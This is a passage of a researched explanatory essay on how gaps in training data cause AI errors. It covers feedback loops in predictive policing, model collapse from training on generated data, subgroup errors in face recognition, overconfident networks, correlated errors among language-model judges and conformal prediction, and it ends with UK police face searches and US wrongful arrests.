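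The Pittsburgh design could also help detect feedback. The extra patrols alternated each week between the two halves of every police zone, so no square received them two weeks in a row. The city could then compare records from similar places with and without extra patrols. A system that always sends patrols to its top-ranked squares would not allow this comparison.

Loops can form around people as well as places. Chicago police kept a list of people whom a model rated most at risk of involvement in gun violence. *Predictions put into practice*, an evaluation of the list's pilot, found that people on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, perhaps because some officers used it to find suspects. If those arrests raised their later risk scores, the list would partly confirm itself. None of these field studies followed a model through years of retraining, so they measure parts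 of the loop but not its long-run effect.

### How rare facts disappear

Text and image generators can form a feedback loop because their outputs can serve directly as training data. Somebody posts a generated article, a crawler copies it, and the next model trains on it. Developers also generate synthetic training data deliberately. Model collapse is the loss of rare content and diversity when models train repeatedly on model outputs.

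Suppose one statement in 1,000 concerns a particular fact. A random sample of 1,000 statements will omit the fact with probability

$$(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

If a fact appears in one in 1,000 of a model's outputs, a random sample of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of leaving it out. A new model trained only on a sample without the fact cannot pass it on. A fact that appears in one in 100 outputs has only a 0.004% chance of being left out, so rare facts tend to disappear first. A sample of 10,000 would almost certainly include the one-in-1,000 fact, but a one-in-10,000 fact would still have a 37% chance of being left out.

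A rare fact can disappear each time a new model trains on the previous model's output. Suppose a fact starts in one of every 1,000 statements. The first model trains on a random sample of 1,000 statements, each later model trains on 1,000 statements from the model before it, and every model reproduces the proportions in its sample exactly. The chance that the fact has disappeared is about 53% after two samples, 73% after five and 84% after ten. Once it is gone, no later model can recover it from this data. Real models may lose it faster because common text-generation settings discard the least likely words.

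Ilia Shumailov and colleagues gave the first widely known demonstration of model collapse in a 2023 preprint, published in a journal in 2024. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates the result for a simple case. A program fits a bell curve to $n$ numbers, draws $n$ new numbers from it, fits another curve to those, and repeats. The curve's spread eventually shrinks to zero, and its expected distance from the original grows without limit.

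The collapse is certain in this case, but it can be slow. The typical variance, a measure of spread, halves about every 70 rounds with 100 numbers in each round, and about every 700 rounds with 1,000 numbers.

### Keeping the real data

In these examples, each round throws away the data from the one before, including the real data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that models need not collapse if developers keep the real data and add the generated examples to them. For the bell curve, Qiao and colleagues cite a proof that under this policy the expected variance settles at a fraction

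$$\alpha_n = \frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}}$$

of its original value. With 100 numbers per round, this is about 98%, compared with zero if each round replaces the last.

Keeping the original data preserves only what the developers collected. If the original 1,000 statements include the rare fact, it stays in the collection permanently. There is a 37% chance that they don't include it, in which case keeping them doesn't help, but adding new real data can. If the developers add a new random sample of 1,000 real statements each round, the chance that five such samples all lack the fact is only 0.7%.

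Synthetic data can also speed up training. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters. Some learned from web pages, some from web pages rephrased by another model, and some from "textbooks" that a model wrote from scratch. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached a given level of performance five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone.

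Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbook-style text alone was notably worse. This may be because a rephrased page can keep the facts of its source, while a generated textbook can contain only what its generator has learned or can work out. Even so, models with a billion parameters eventually did better when trained on a mixture with one-third textbooks than on web text alone.

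Kang and colleagues call their results mixed evidence on model collapse. The experiments show that a large share of synthetic text need not harm a model, but they cover only one round of training on generated text. They also measured harm mainly by the model's average error in predicting 15 collections of English text. A model could lose many rare facts, or most of what it knew in a smaller language, with little effect on that average.

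### Selecting against an incomplete reference

Developers usually filter generated examples before training on them. If a program can recognise every correct answer, as a proof checker can recognise a valid proof, this filtering can stabilise repeated training or even improve the model. But many filters compare the examples with a set of real ones, and that set may be incomplete. A hospital that treats mostly older patients might keep the generated scans that look most like its own and discard realistic scans of younger people.

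Qiao and colleagues prove that such a filter can cause collapse even when developers keep all their earlier data. If the filter always keeps the examples closest to one target, the variety of the collection falls toward zero, roughly in proportion to $t^{-\psi}$, where $t$ is the number of rounds and $\psi$ is a positive number that tends to be larger for stricter filters.

An invented example shows why keeping the real data is not enough. A hospital has 1,000 real scans, and 1% of them show younger patients. Each round, a model generates scans in the same proportions as the whole collection, and a filter selects 1,000 of them to add. The filter is one-fifth as likely to keep a scan of a younger patient as it is to keep the average scan. Younger patients therefore make up only 0.2% of the first selected batch, which lowers their share of the collection to 0.6%. The next model starts from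 that share, and after ten rounds it has fallen to 0.16%. The hospital still has all its real scans, but they are now only 1,000 of the 11,000 in the collection.

Qiao and colleagues also trained image generators for ten rounds on three collections of photographs. CenterMatch keeps the images closest to the average of a reference set, while CovMatch tries to match how the reference images vary. In this test, the reference sets were skewed. The table shows recall, which measures how much of the variety in real images the generated ones cover:

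| Selection method | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| CenterMatch | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| CovMatch | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Combined reference | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Selecting images by comparison with a skewed reference reduced variety on CIFAR-10 but did better than random selection on the other two collections, so the experiments support the warning less consistently than the theorem does. Qiao and colleagues trained the first generator on the real images and then used them as references, but did not add them to the growing training collection, so the experiments do not show how much protection that would have given.

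Combining information from several reference sets gave the best results. Qiao and colleagues designed a way for institutions such as hospitals to do this without exchanging raw data. This should help when one hospital has kinds of patients that another lacks, but it cannot represent kinds of patients missing from all the hospitals.

A developer who only counts the outputs in each category may miss the loss. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly trained small image generators on mixtures of real and generated pictures of clothing and bags, with noise added to some of the generated ones. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the outputs as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Other images had drifted into the "bag" category,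 and real-looking bags had become less typical.

### Laboratory loops and deployed models

Models collapse most dramatically when they train on small samples, generated data replaces all the real data, and the process repeats many times. Developers of deployed language models can instead keep old text, collect new text and filter generated text. Kang and colleagues noted in 2025 that catastrophic failures were not widespread and that there was little large-scale evidence from practical pretraining. Leading models also store nearly all the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, which is hard to reconcile with a general collapse.

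Wikipedia facts are an easy test, however, because many websites repeat them. Less common accounts are at greater risk of being lost. In ElephantBench, the leading models left out a documented account in nearly half their answers. If people use such models to write web pages, the next crawl will contain more copies of the common account and few new copies of the other. The older pages may still be online, but Pan and colleagues built ElephantBench from pages that a standard quality filter would remove. A developer who used that filter and added generated text could lose the less common account without any drop in overall performance.

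Researchers could test whether this is happening by training two models on the same web crawl, one with the AI-generated pages and one without, and comparing their recall of rare facts and minority accounts. They would have to repeat this over several rounds and keep the amount of human-written text the same. Developers rarely disclose enough about their training data for outsiders to run this test on deployed models.

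## Why gaps go unnoticed and how they are found

Developers usually judge a system by its average accuracy on a test. A system that is right 98% of the time on 95% of cases and 60% of the time on the other 5% has an overall accuracy of 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 60 = 96.1%, which looks fine. If an update raises the 98% to 99% but lowers the 60% to 45%, overall accuracy rises to 96.3%, and the developers will probably release the update.

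An average can also hide how often a model guesses. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) compares two models with 85% accuracy, one that declines 5% of questions and one that declines 40%. If the 85% covers only the questions they answer, the first gives about 14 wrong answers per 100 questions and the second gives 9. Leaderboards generally don't show this difference.

Developers can report results for each group separately only if the test includes enough members of each one and somebody recorded which group each person belongs to.

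### Gender Shades

Test data often come from the same source as the training data and have the same gaps. The best-known demonstration concerns commercial software that labels faces as male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) began by examining two public benchmarks, Adience and IJB-A. People with lighter skin made up 86.2% of Adience and 79.6% of IJB-A, which the US government had designed to be geographically diverse. Only 22 of the 500 people in IJB-A (4.4%) were women with darker skin.

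Buolamwini and Gebru then built their own benchmark from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Women with darker skin made up 21.3% of it. In spring 2017 they used it to test products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table shows the percentage of faces that each product got wrong. The last column is a calculation of what the overall figure would have been with IJB-A's mix of people and the same error rate for each group:

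| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Overall | With IJB-A's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 | 5.1 |

Looking at sex or skin type alone would have understated the problem. IBM's product was wrong on 20.3% of all women and 22.4% of all people with darker skin, but on 34.7% of women with darker skin.

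The African photographs were generally of lower quality than the European ones, but the pattern was much the same within South Africa, where the photographs were consistent. The companies had not disclosed their training data, so the audit could not establish that missing examples caused the errors.

All three companies had released new versions by August 2018, when a follow-up audit tested them on the same photographs. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap in error rates between the best and worst groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Two companies outside the original audit, Amazon and Kairos, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women and made no errors on lighter-skinned men. This suggests that naming companies publicly helped, although nobody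 had measured Amazon's and Kairos's earlier performance.

IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while the follow-up audit found 17.0%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%, so its figure left out women for whom the product's score was lower.

### Confidence far from the training data

IBM's confidence scores gave some warning in 2017, since they were lower for darker-skinned women than for other groups. But a system's confidence doesn't always fall when the input is unfamiliar. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that it can rise almost to 100% in a very common kind of neural network.

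Each unit in a ReLU network passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero. The network therefore divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions and applies a single linear formula within each. If someone multiplies an input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the score for each class changes in a straight line, and the gap $g$ between the top two scores almost always grows without limit. With two classes, the network's confidence is

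$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

If a network is choosing between two classes, a gap of 2 between their scores gives 88% confidence. Multiplying the input by five might raise the gap to 10 and the confidence to 99.995%, even though the new input resembles nothing in the training data. Developers often calibrate a network by dividing all its scores by a constant, but this only makes confidence rise more slowly as the input grows.

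The proof assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel brightness has a maximum, so Hein and colleagues also tested networks on ordinary images. One network, trained to recognise ten kinds of animal and vehicle, averaged 95% confidence on new photographs of those kinds. Its average confidence was still 80% on photographs of house numbers and 83% on random noise.

They then trained a network to give low confidence on noise and on images close to noise. Its confidence fell to 10% on noise, the lowest possible with ten classes, and to 26% on house numbers. It made no more errors than before on the original task. But its confidence stayed at 76% on photographs of other kinds of object. The white dog is probably a similar case, because it looks much more like the training photographs than noise does.

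*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to a neural network and proves that confidence in the original classes then cannot become arbitrarily high on inputs far from the training data. This doesn't help with unfamiliar cases close to the training data.

### How well language models admit ignorance

Language models have become much better at this, but unevenly. *AA-Omniscience* tells models to answer only if they are confident. In November 2025 the best net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 4.8. GPT-5 tied for the highest percentage of right answers, at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it did not get fully right.

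In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, with 79% of answers right and a net score of 67. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of those it did not get right. Two Gemini 4 models had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the next lowest, at 8%, so a low rate does not indicate broad knowledge.

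A model that declines when it should may still give unreliable confidence scores for the questions it answers. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, tested 14 models on 3,000 questions they were unlikely to be able to answer, about invented things, events after the training data ended, very obscure facts, and details missing from a supplied document. Combined scores for restraint and calibration ranged from 0.31 to 0.81 (out of 1), even though the models were nearly perfect at finding details that the document did contain. Models that were better at declining were not reliably better calibrated, though 14 models are too few to be sure.

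The wording of a question also affects whether a model accepts a false term. In *PhantomBench*, the six main models treated an invented concept as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. A user who has come across a false term is more likely to ask what it means than whether it exists.

Missing details in a medical case may be harder to notice than an odd name. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed clinical information needed to answer questions and gave models the option to say that information was missing. The best model tested, the now outdated GPT-4o, did so only 38.2% of the time.

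Developers can train models to abstain. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling an earlier model's answers to each question 16 times to find which ones it usually answered correctly. Later training favoured questions that the model sometimes answered wrongly and sometimes abstained from, so that it could learn to prefer abstaining. These tasks made up only about 3% of one stage of training. Confident errors fell, while accuracy on questions the model could usually answer stayed about level. However, the method depends on a correct answer key. If the key contains the same myth as the training text, training will reward the model for repeating it.

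### Second opinions from other models

Many developers have one language model check another. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that judge the same statements. If they accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the false ones, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the share that both accept is

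$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If a weaker model accepts 10% of false statements, a stronger one accepts 5%, and their errors are uncorrelated, only 0.5% of false statements are accepted by both. With a correlation of 0.3, that share rises to about 2.5%, so the weaker model misses half of the stronger one's errors. At worst the share is 5%, and the weaker model catches none of the stronger one's errors.

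Choosing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, using simple classifiers to infer from each model's internal state whether it judged a statement true. With one type of classifier, the correlation between models was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of the individual models mattered at least as much as the differences between them.

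*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models made more similar errors. A model used as a judge tended to overrate weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it shared the mistake.

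Adding more models does not remove the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. For $k$ models whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the equivalent number of independent votes is

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}\approx 2.2$$

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. "Right" means agreeing with the majority of 100 people, who often disagreed about these sentences, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable readings.

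Shared mistakes may be especially common in subjects that the training text covers thinly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

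Sometimes every model tested gets the same question wrong. Chen (2026) found in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that 67 models available in mid-2026 all missed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, so no method of choosing among their answers could have solved those 17. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six science questions, out of 198, on which four models had unanimously given a wrong answer. Four of the six were genuine shared errors, and each came from a common convention or assumption, such as reporting a quantity of heat per mole.

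Diversity can still help a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) chose groups of models that seemed to produce their answers in different ways. In majority votes, these groups gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, on a very hard test called Humanity's Last Exam, but the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered on that test.

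Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They ask two models separately whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and whether it is larger. If both models say yes to both questions, they must share an error. Suppose two models accept the false statement in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The check reveals those 6. In the other 4, both models give consistent but wrong answers, which the check can't distinguish from correct ones.

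### Searching for unknown unknowns

Unknown unknowns, the confident errors that nobody is looking for, are the hardest to find. *Learning to Live with Strange Error* (Rathkopf and Heinrichs, 2023) compares a hypothetical cancer specialist who is right in 950 of 1,000 cases with an AI system that is right in 990. The system is more reliable, but its accuracy doesn't show what kind of mistakes it makes in the other ten cases. Doctors have some idea which cases other doctors find hard, but an AI system's errors can be harder to predict. For example, few people would have guessed that a classifier could label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99% confidence after an alteration too slight to see.

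People sometimes find such errors by reading the model, as the doctors did with the asthma rule in the pneumonia data, but this doesn't work when the model is too opaque to read. In *Beat the Machine* (2015), Joshua Attenberg, Panos Ipeirotis and Foster Provost paid online workers to find web pages that a classifier would get wrong, such as hate speech that it labeled harmless. Workers earned more when the classifier was more confident in its mistake. They found more errors than standard testing did, especially ones made with high confidence, and many of the errors belonged to whole areas that the classifier had missed.

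Attenberg and colleagues' approach depends on what the workers know, so workers who speak only English will not find failures in Twi. Because the workers deliberately look for failures, their results don't measure how common those failures are in ordinary use.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' guided search starts with a pool of cases that the system has classified confidently. A program groups similar cases, and a person labels a few from each group. The program then selects more cases from groups where errors have been found, while still sampling the others occasionally. Suppose 100 of 10,000 confident answers are wrong, and 80 of those errors are in a group of 400 similar cases. Checking 200 cases at random would reveal about two errors, while checking 200 from that group would reveal about 40. In tests on text and images with deliberately skewed training data, the method found more confident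 errors than competing methods for the same number of labels. The pool has to contain the kind of case missing from the training data, so if the training photographs included no white dogs, the developers would need to add photographs from somewhere that has them.

Other programs look for failing subgroups in test data that people have labelled. *Domino* (2022), by Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues, uses a model trained on both images and text to group test images with similar content and errors, and suggests a phrase to describe each group. The researchers tested it in 1,235 settings where they already knew which subgroup was failing. It identified 36% of these subgroups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Programs of this kind cannot find a subgroup that is absent from the test data.

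It may also report subgroups that did badly only by chance, just as testing 1,000 variables turns up chance correlations. Developers therefore need to test any suspected subgroup on new cases.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the developers photograph 30 white dogs and the system gets all of them right. If its true error rate on white dogs is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{30}$. With an error rate of 9.5%, that chance is

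$$(1-0.095)^{30}\approx 0.05$$

The test therefore rules out error rates above about 10%, with 95% confidence, but not rates of 5% or 9%. When a test finds no mistakes, dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. To rule out an error rate above 1%, the developers would need 299 cases without a mistake. If white dogs made up 5% of the photographs in use, a random test set would need about 6,000 photographs to include that many, so it takes much less work to look for white dogs specifically.

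When there are some errors, the same reasoning gives a range for the error rate. Chen's 17 failures in 330 problems are a rate of 5.2%, with a 95% range of 3.0% to 8.1%. These calculations assume that the cases are a random sample from the group. Thirty photographs of the same white dog would provide very little evidence about other white dogs.

### Conformal prediction

In conformal prediction, a system gives a set of answers that will contain the right one a chosen share of the time, instead of one answer with a confidence score. For example, a hospital that wants the sets to contain the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time could calibrate its diagnostic system on 99 scans with known diagnoses that the system did not train on.

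1. For each scan, it calculates an error score, for example 1 minus the system's confidence in the right diagnosis.
2. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as a threshold.
3. For a new patient, it calculates a score for every possible diagnosis and lists all those at or below the threshold.

If the new patient is like the other 99, the score for her true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the true diagnosis is on the list. This 90% chance holds even if the system's confidence scores are badly calibrated, although a poor system will produce long lists.

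The technical condition is exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases carries no information. It fails if the new patients come from a different hospital or have a different mix of diseases.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee covers only the average over all patients. If the lists contain the right diagnosis for 92% of patients in a group that makes up 95% of the total, and for 52% of the rest, the overall figure is 0.95 × 92 + 0.05 × 52 = 90%. The hospital has kept its promise, but the lists omit the right diagnosis for almost half of the smaller group.

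The hospital can calculate a separate threshold for each group if it knows who belongs to which group and has enough scans from each. For a 90% guarantee, it needs at least nine scans per group. If it has scans from only five young women who had heart attacks, the threshold would have to be the sixth-smallest of five scores, which doesn't exist, so the list for that group would have to include every possible diagnosis to meet the guarantee.

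A related method lets a language model abstain so that wrong answers stay below a chosen rate. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that this limits the chance that a question gets a wrong answer, not the error rate among the answers the model gives. A model that answers 10 of 100 questions and gets five wrong meets a 5% limit, even though half of its answers are wrong.

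### Documentation and the EU's data rules

A record of how people collected a dataset can reveal gaps before anyone trains a system on it. In 2018 Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, and several colleagues proposed such a record in *Datasheets for Datasets*. A datasheet records why a dataset exists, what it contains, who collected it and how, and which uses it does not suit. The "AI Blindspot" cards hosted by MIT Media Lab similarly prompt teams to ask whether their data represent the communities a system may affect and whether conditions have changed since the system's design. But developers can only write down what they know, so a datasheet for IJB-A could not have reported the share of darker-skinned women until somebody counted them.

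Many datasets have little documentation. Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou examined 7,433 descriptions of datasets on Hugging Face in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024). Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had text in every section the site recommends, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. The section on social impact, biases and limitations tended to have the least text. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that developers of leading AI models scored an average of 40 out of 100 for openness, down from 58 in 2024, and that training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about.

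There is some evidence that people use documentation when they have it. In *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021), Karen Boyd asked 23 participants to think aloud while working with a deliberately problematic dataset. The 11 who also received a datasheet raised ethical problems earlier and more often than the others. The study was small and did not measure whether participants went on to build better systems.

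The European Union will legally require checks of this kind for some systems. Article 10 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Their developers must document where their data came from, examine it for biases that could harm people or lead to discrimination, and identify gaps. Training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. It must also suit the place and setting in which people will use the system. Testing groups separately would often require sensitive data such as ethnicity, which the Act lets developers process under strict conditions to detect bias.

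The Act does not specify how many examples of a group are sufficient. Article 10 also does not apply to general-purpose language models as such. Their developers have the lighter duty of publishing a summary of the training content.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, nobody can measure whether Article 10 leads developers to collect better data.

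## From wrong outputs to harmful decisions

A gap in training data harms a person only if it causes an error, someone relies on the output, an action follows, and the person ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been. Few studies show all of these steps.

Suppose a hospital's system reads 10,000 scans and misses a disease in 100 of them. Doctors accept the result in 60 of those cases. Ten of the 60 patients happen to get the right treatment for another reason, and 50 go home untreated. Of those 50, 20 become seriously ill when prompt treatment would have prevented it. The number harmed is a product of conditional probabilities:

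$$10{,}000 \times \underbrace{0.01}_{\text{error}} \times \underbrace{0.60}_{\text{reliance}} \times \underbrace{0.83}_{\text{action}} \times \underbrace{0.40}_{\text{harm}} \approx 20$$

Gaps in the training data may have caused only some of these cases. If a system trained on complete data would still have missed the disease in 70 of the 100 scans, the gaps account for the other 30 errors and, if all the errors are equally dangerous, for about six of the 20 patients.

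*Gender Shades* measured errors in commercial products but not how people acted on them. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the health-cost algorithm's unequal scores to its label. Hospitals used such scores to choose patients, but the study did not measure whether the patients left out became sicker as a result. In the pneumonia project, the neural network did not affect any patient's care because the researchers decided not to use it on patients.

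### UK police face searches

British police can search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs taken of people in custody. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera. Software scores how closely each custody photograph resembles it and returns the best matches. Forces run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test it commissioned.

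The National Physical Laboratory's test, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and teenage police cadets. The laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. The person was in the collection in 3,513 searches and absent from it in 3,914.

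When the person is absent, every face the software returns belongs to somebody else. The false positive identification rate is the share of these searches that return at least one face scoring above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold removes wrong faces, but it also removes some right ones. The table gives percentages of searches:

| Threshold | Right person found, if present | False positives: white | Asian | Black | Black women |
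|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 11.6 | 43.7 | 51.0 | 71.6 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 2.4 | 18.6 | 23.7 | 38.5 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the software would return a stranger's face in about 99 of every 1,000 searches for Black women who are not in the collection, compared with about four for Black men and one for white women. The 9.9% rate for Black women is uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 5% to 15%, because the volunteers included only 60 Black women. At 0.90 the false positives disappeared, but the software found only 86.9% of the Black volunteers who were in the collection, compared with 91.3% of the white and 97.9% of the Asian ones.

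A false positive affects the person in the custody photograph, who may become a suspect. That person usually belongs to the same group as the person police are looking for, so which groups are affected depends partly on whom police search for. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated its results for a threshold of 0.70, assuming that the people searched for had the same demographic mix as people arrested in England and Wales. Black women made up about 1% of the arrests it used but 9% of the top-ranked wrong faces. White men made up 69% of the arrests and 29% of the wrong faces, so they were still the largest group affected.

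The laboratory did not examine the software's training data, so the test shows unequal error rates but not their cause. Plausible explanations include too few photographs of Black women in the training data and poor lighting of darker skin in the photographs. The test also used an old version of the software, which its maker, Cognitec, released in 2020 and has updated several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

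### The setting police preferred

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports, based on internal documents, that police chiefs learned of the technology's bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It also cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, so the council reversed the order a month after issuing it.

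It is unclear how many of the lost leads were useful. In the laboratory's test, even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about 8% of the correct matches, while in police use three-quarters of the searches that had produced leads stopped producing them. Either many of those leads were wrong, or real police images match less well than posed photographs of volunteers, or both. The published figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

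The Home Office and the police chiefs would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. But the Home Office says that at the police's setting, the software finds the right person, if present, in over 99% of searches. In the test, it did this only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. If that figure comes from the same test, the false positive rates in actual use could be those in the upper rows of the table, or higher, because a collection of 19 million faces contains more potential lookalikes than one of 180,000.

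Before a match leads to an arrest, a trained operator and then an investigating officer must compare the faces, and the Home Office says they must always look for other evidence too. The laboratory did not test these human checks. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from the database's face searches, although nobody knows how many people police had questioned after a false match. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee forces, agreed that there was no evidence of harm to any individual, but said this was "more by luck than design" (APCC, 2025).

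The absence of reports is weak evidence of safety because errors can go unnoticed, just as a bank learns little about the applicants it refuses. Someone whom police question and release may never learn that a face search led to them, so they have no reason to complain about it. Even the data regulator, the ICO, had not known of the bias. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it disappointing that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

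The government has bought a replacement from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same photographs in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). Within a certain range of thresholds, the algorithm found every volunteer who was present and returned no strangers, so it showed no difference between groups. Outside that range, differences reappeared. At a very high threshold, it found 95.3% of the Black men but only 90.2% of the Black women.

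This is a large improvement, but as with the 30 white dogs, the sample is small. A perfect score on 60 Black women rules out only a problem that affects more than about 5% of Black women. The test also used good photographs, and blurred security footage may need a different threshold. The Home Office planned to try the new software in operational conditions in early 2026.

Oversight has been slower to change. In August 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reported that the ICO had audited five police forces and wanted better staff training, senior oversight and checks for bias. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (November 2026), the Home Office promises a law on police face recognition and an independent body with powers to enforce standards.

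### Wrongful arrests in the United States

American cases show more of the later steps from wrong output to harmful decision. More than a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years have involved face recognition, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). That count includes only cases that became public. The Florida man is now suing several law enforcement agencies, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026).

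In July 2025, US Marshals in Tennessee arrested a 50-year-old grandmother named Lipps at gunpoint while she was looking after four young children. She spent six months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Her complaint alleges that North Dakota police treated a facial recognition match as sufficient grounds for arrest and had nothing to corroborate it (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, 2026).

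A Kentucky case has gone further in court. Police in Florence arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He says in his complaint that the department's own policy allowed officers to use a face recognition match only as a lead. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit against the detective proceed, writing that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the detective did what Osorio alleges.

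Skipping the checks is apparently common. *Arrested by AI* (2025), a Washington Post investigation, found 15 police departments in 12 states that had arrested people after a face match without independent evidence against them. It examined eight wrongful arrests and concluded that basic police work, such as checking an alibi, would have cleared most of the suspects.

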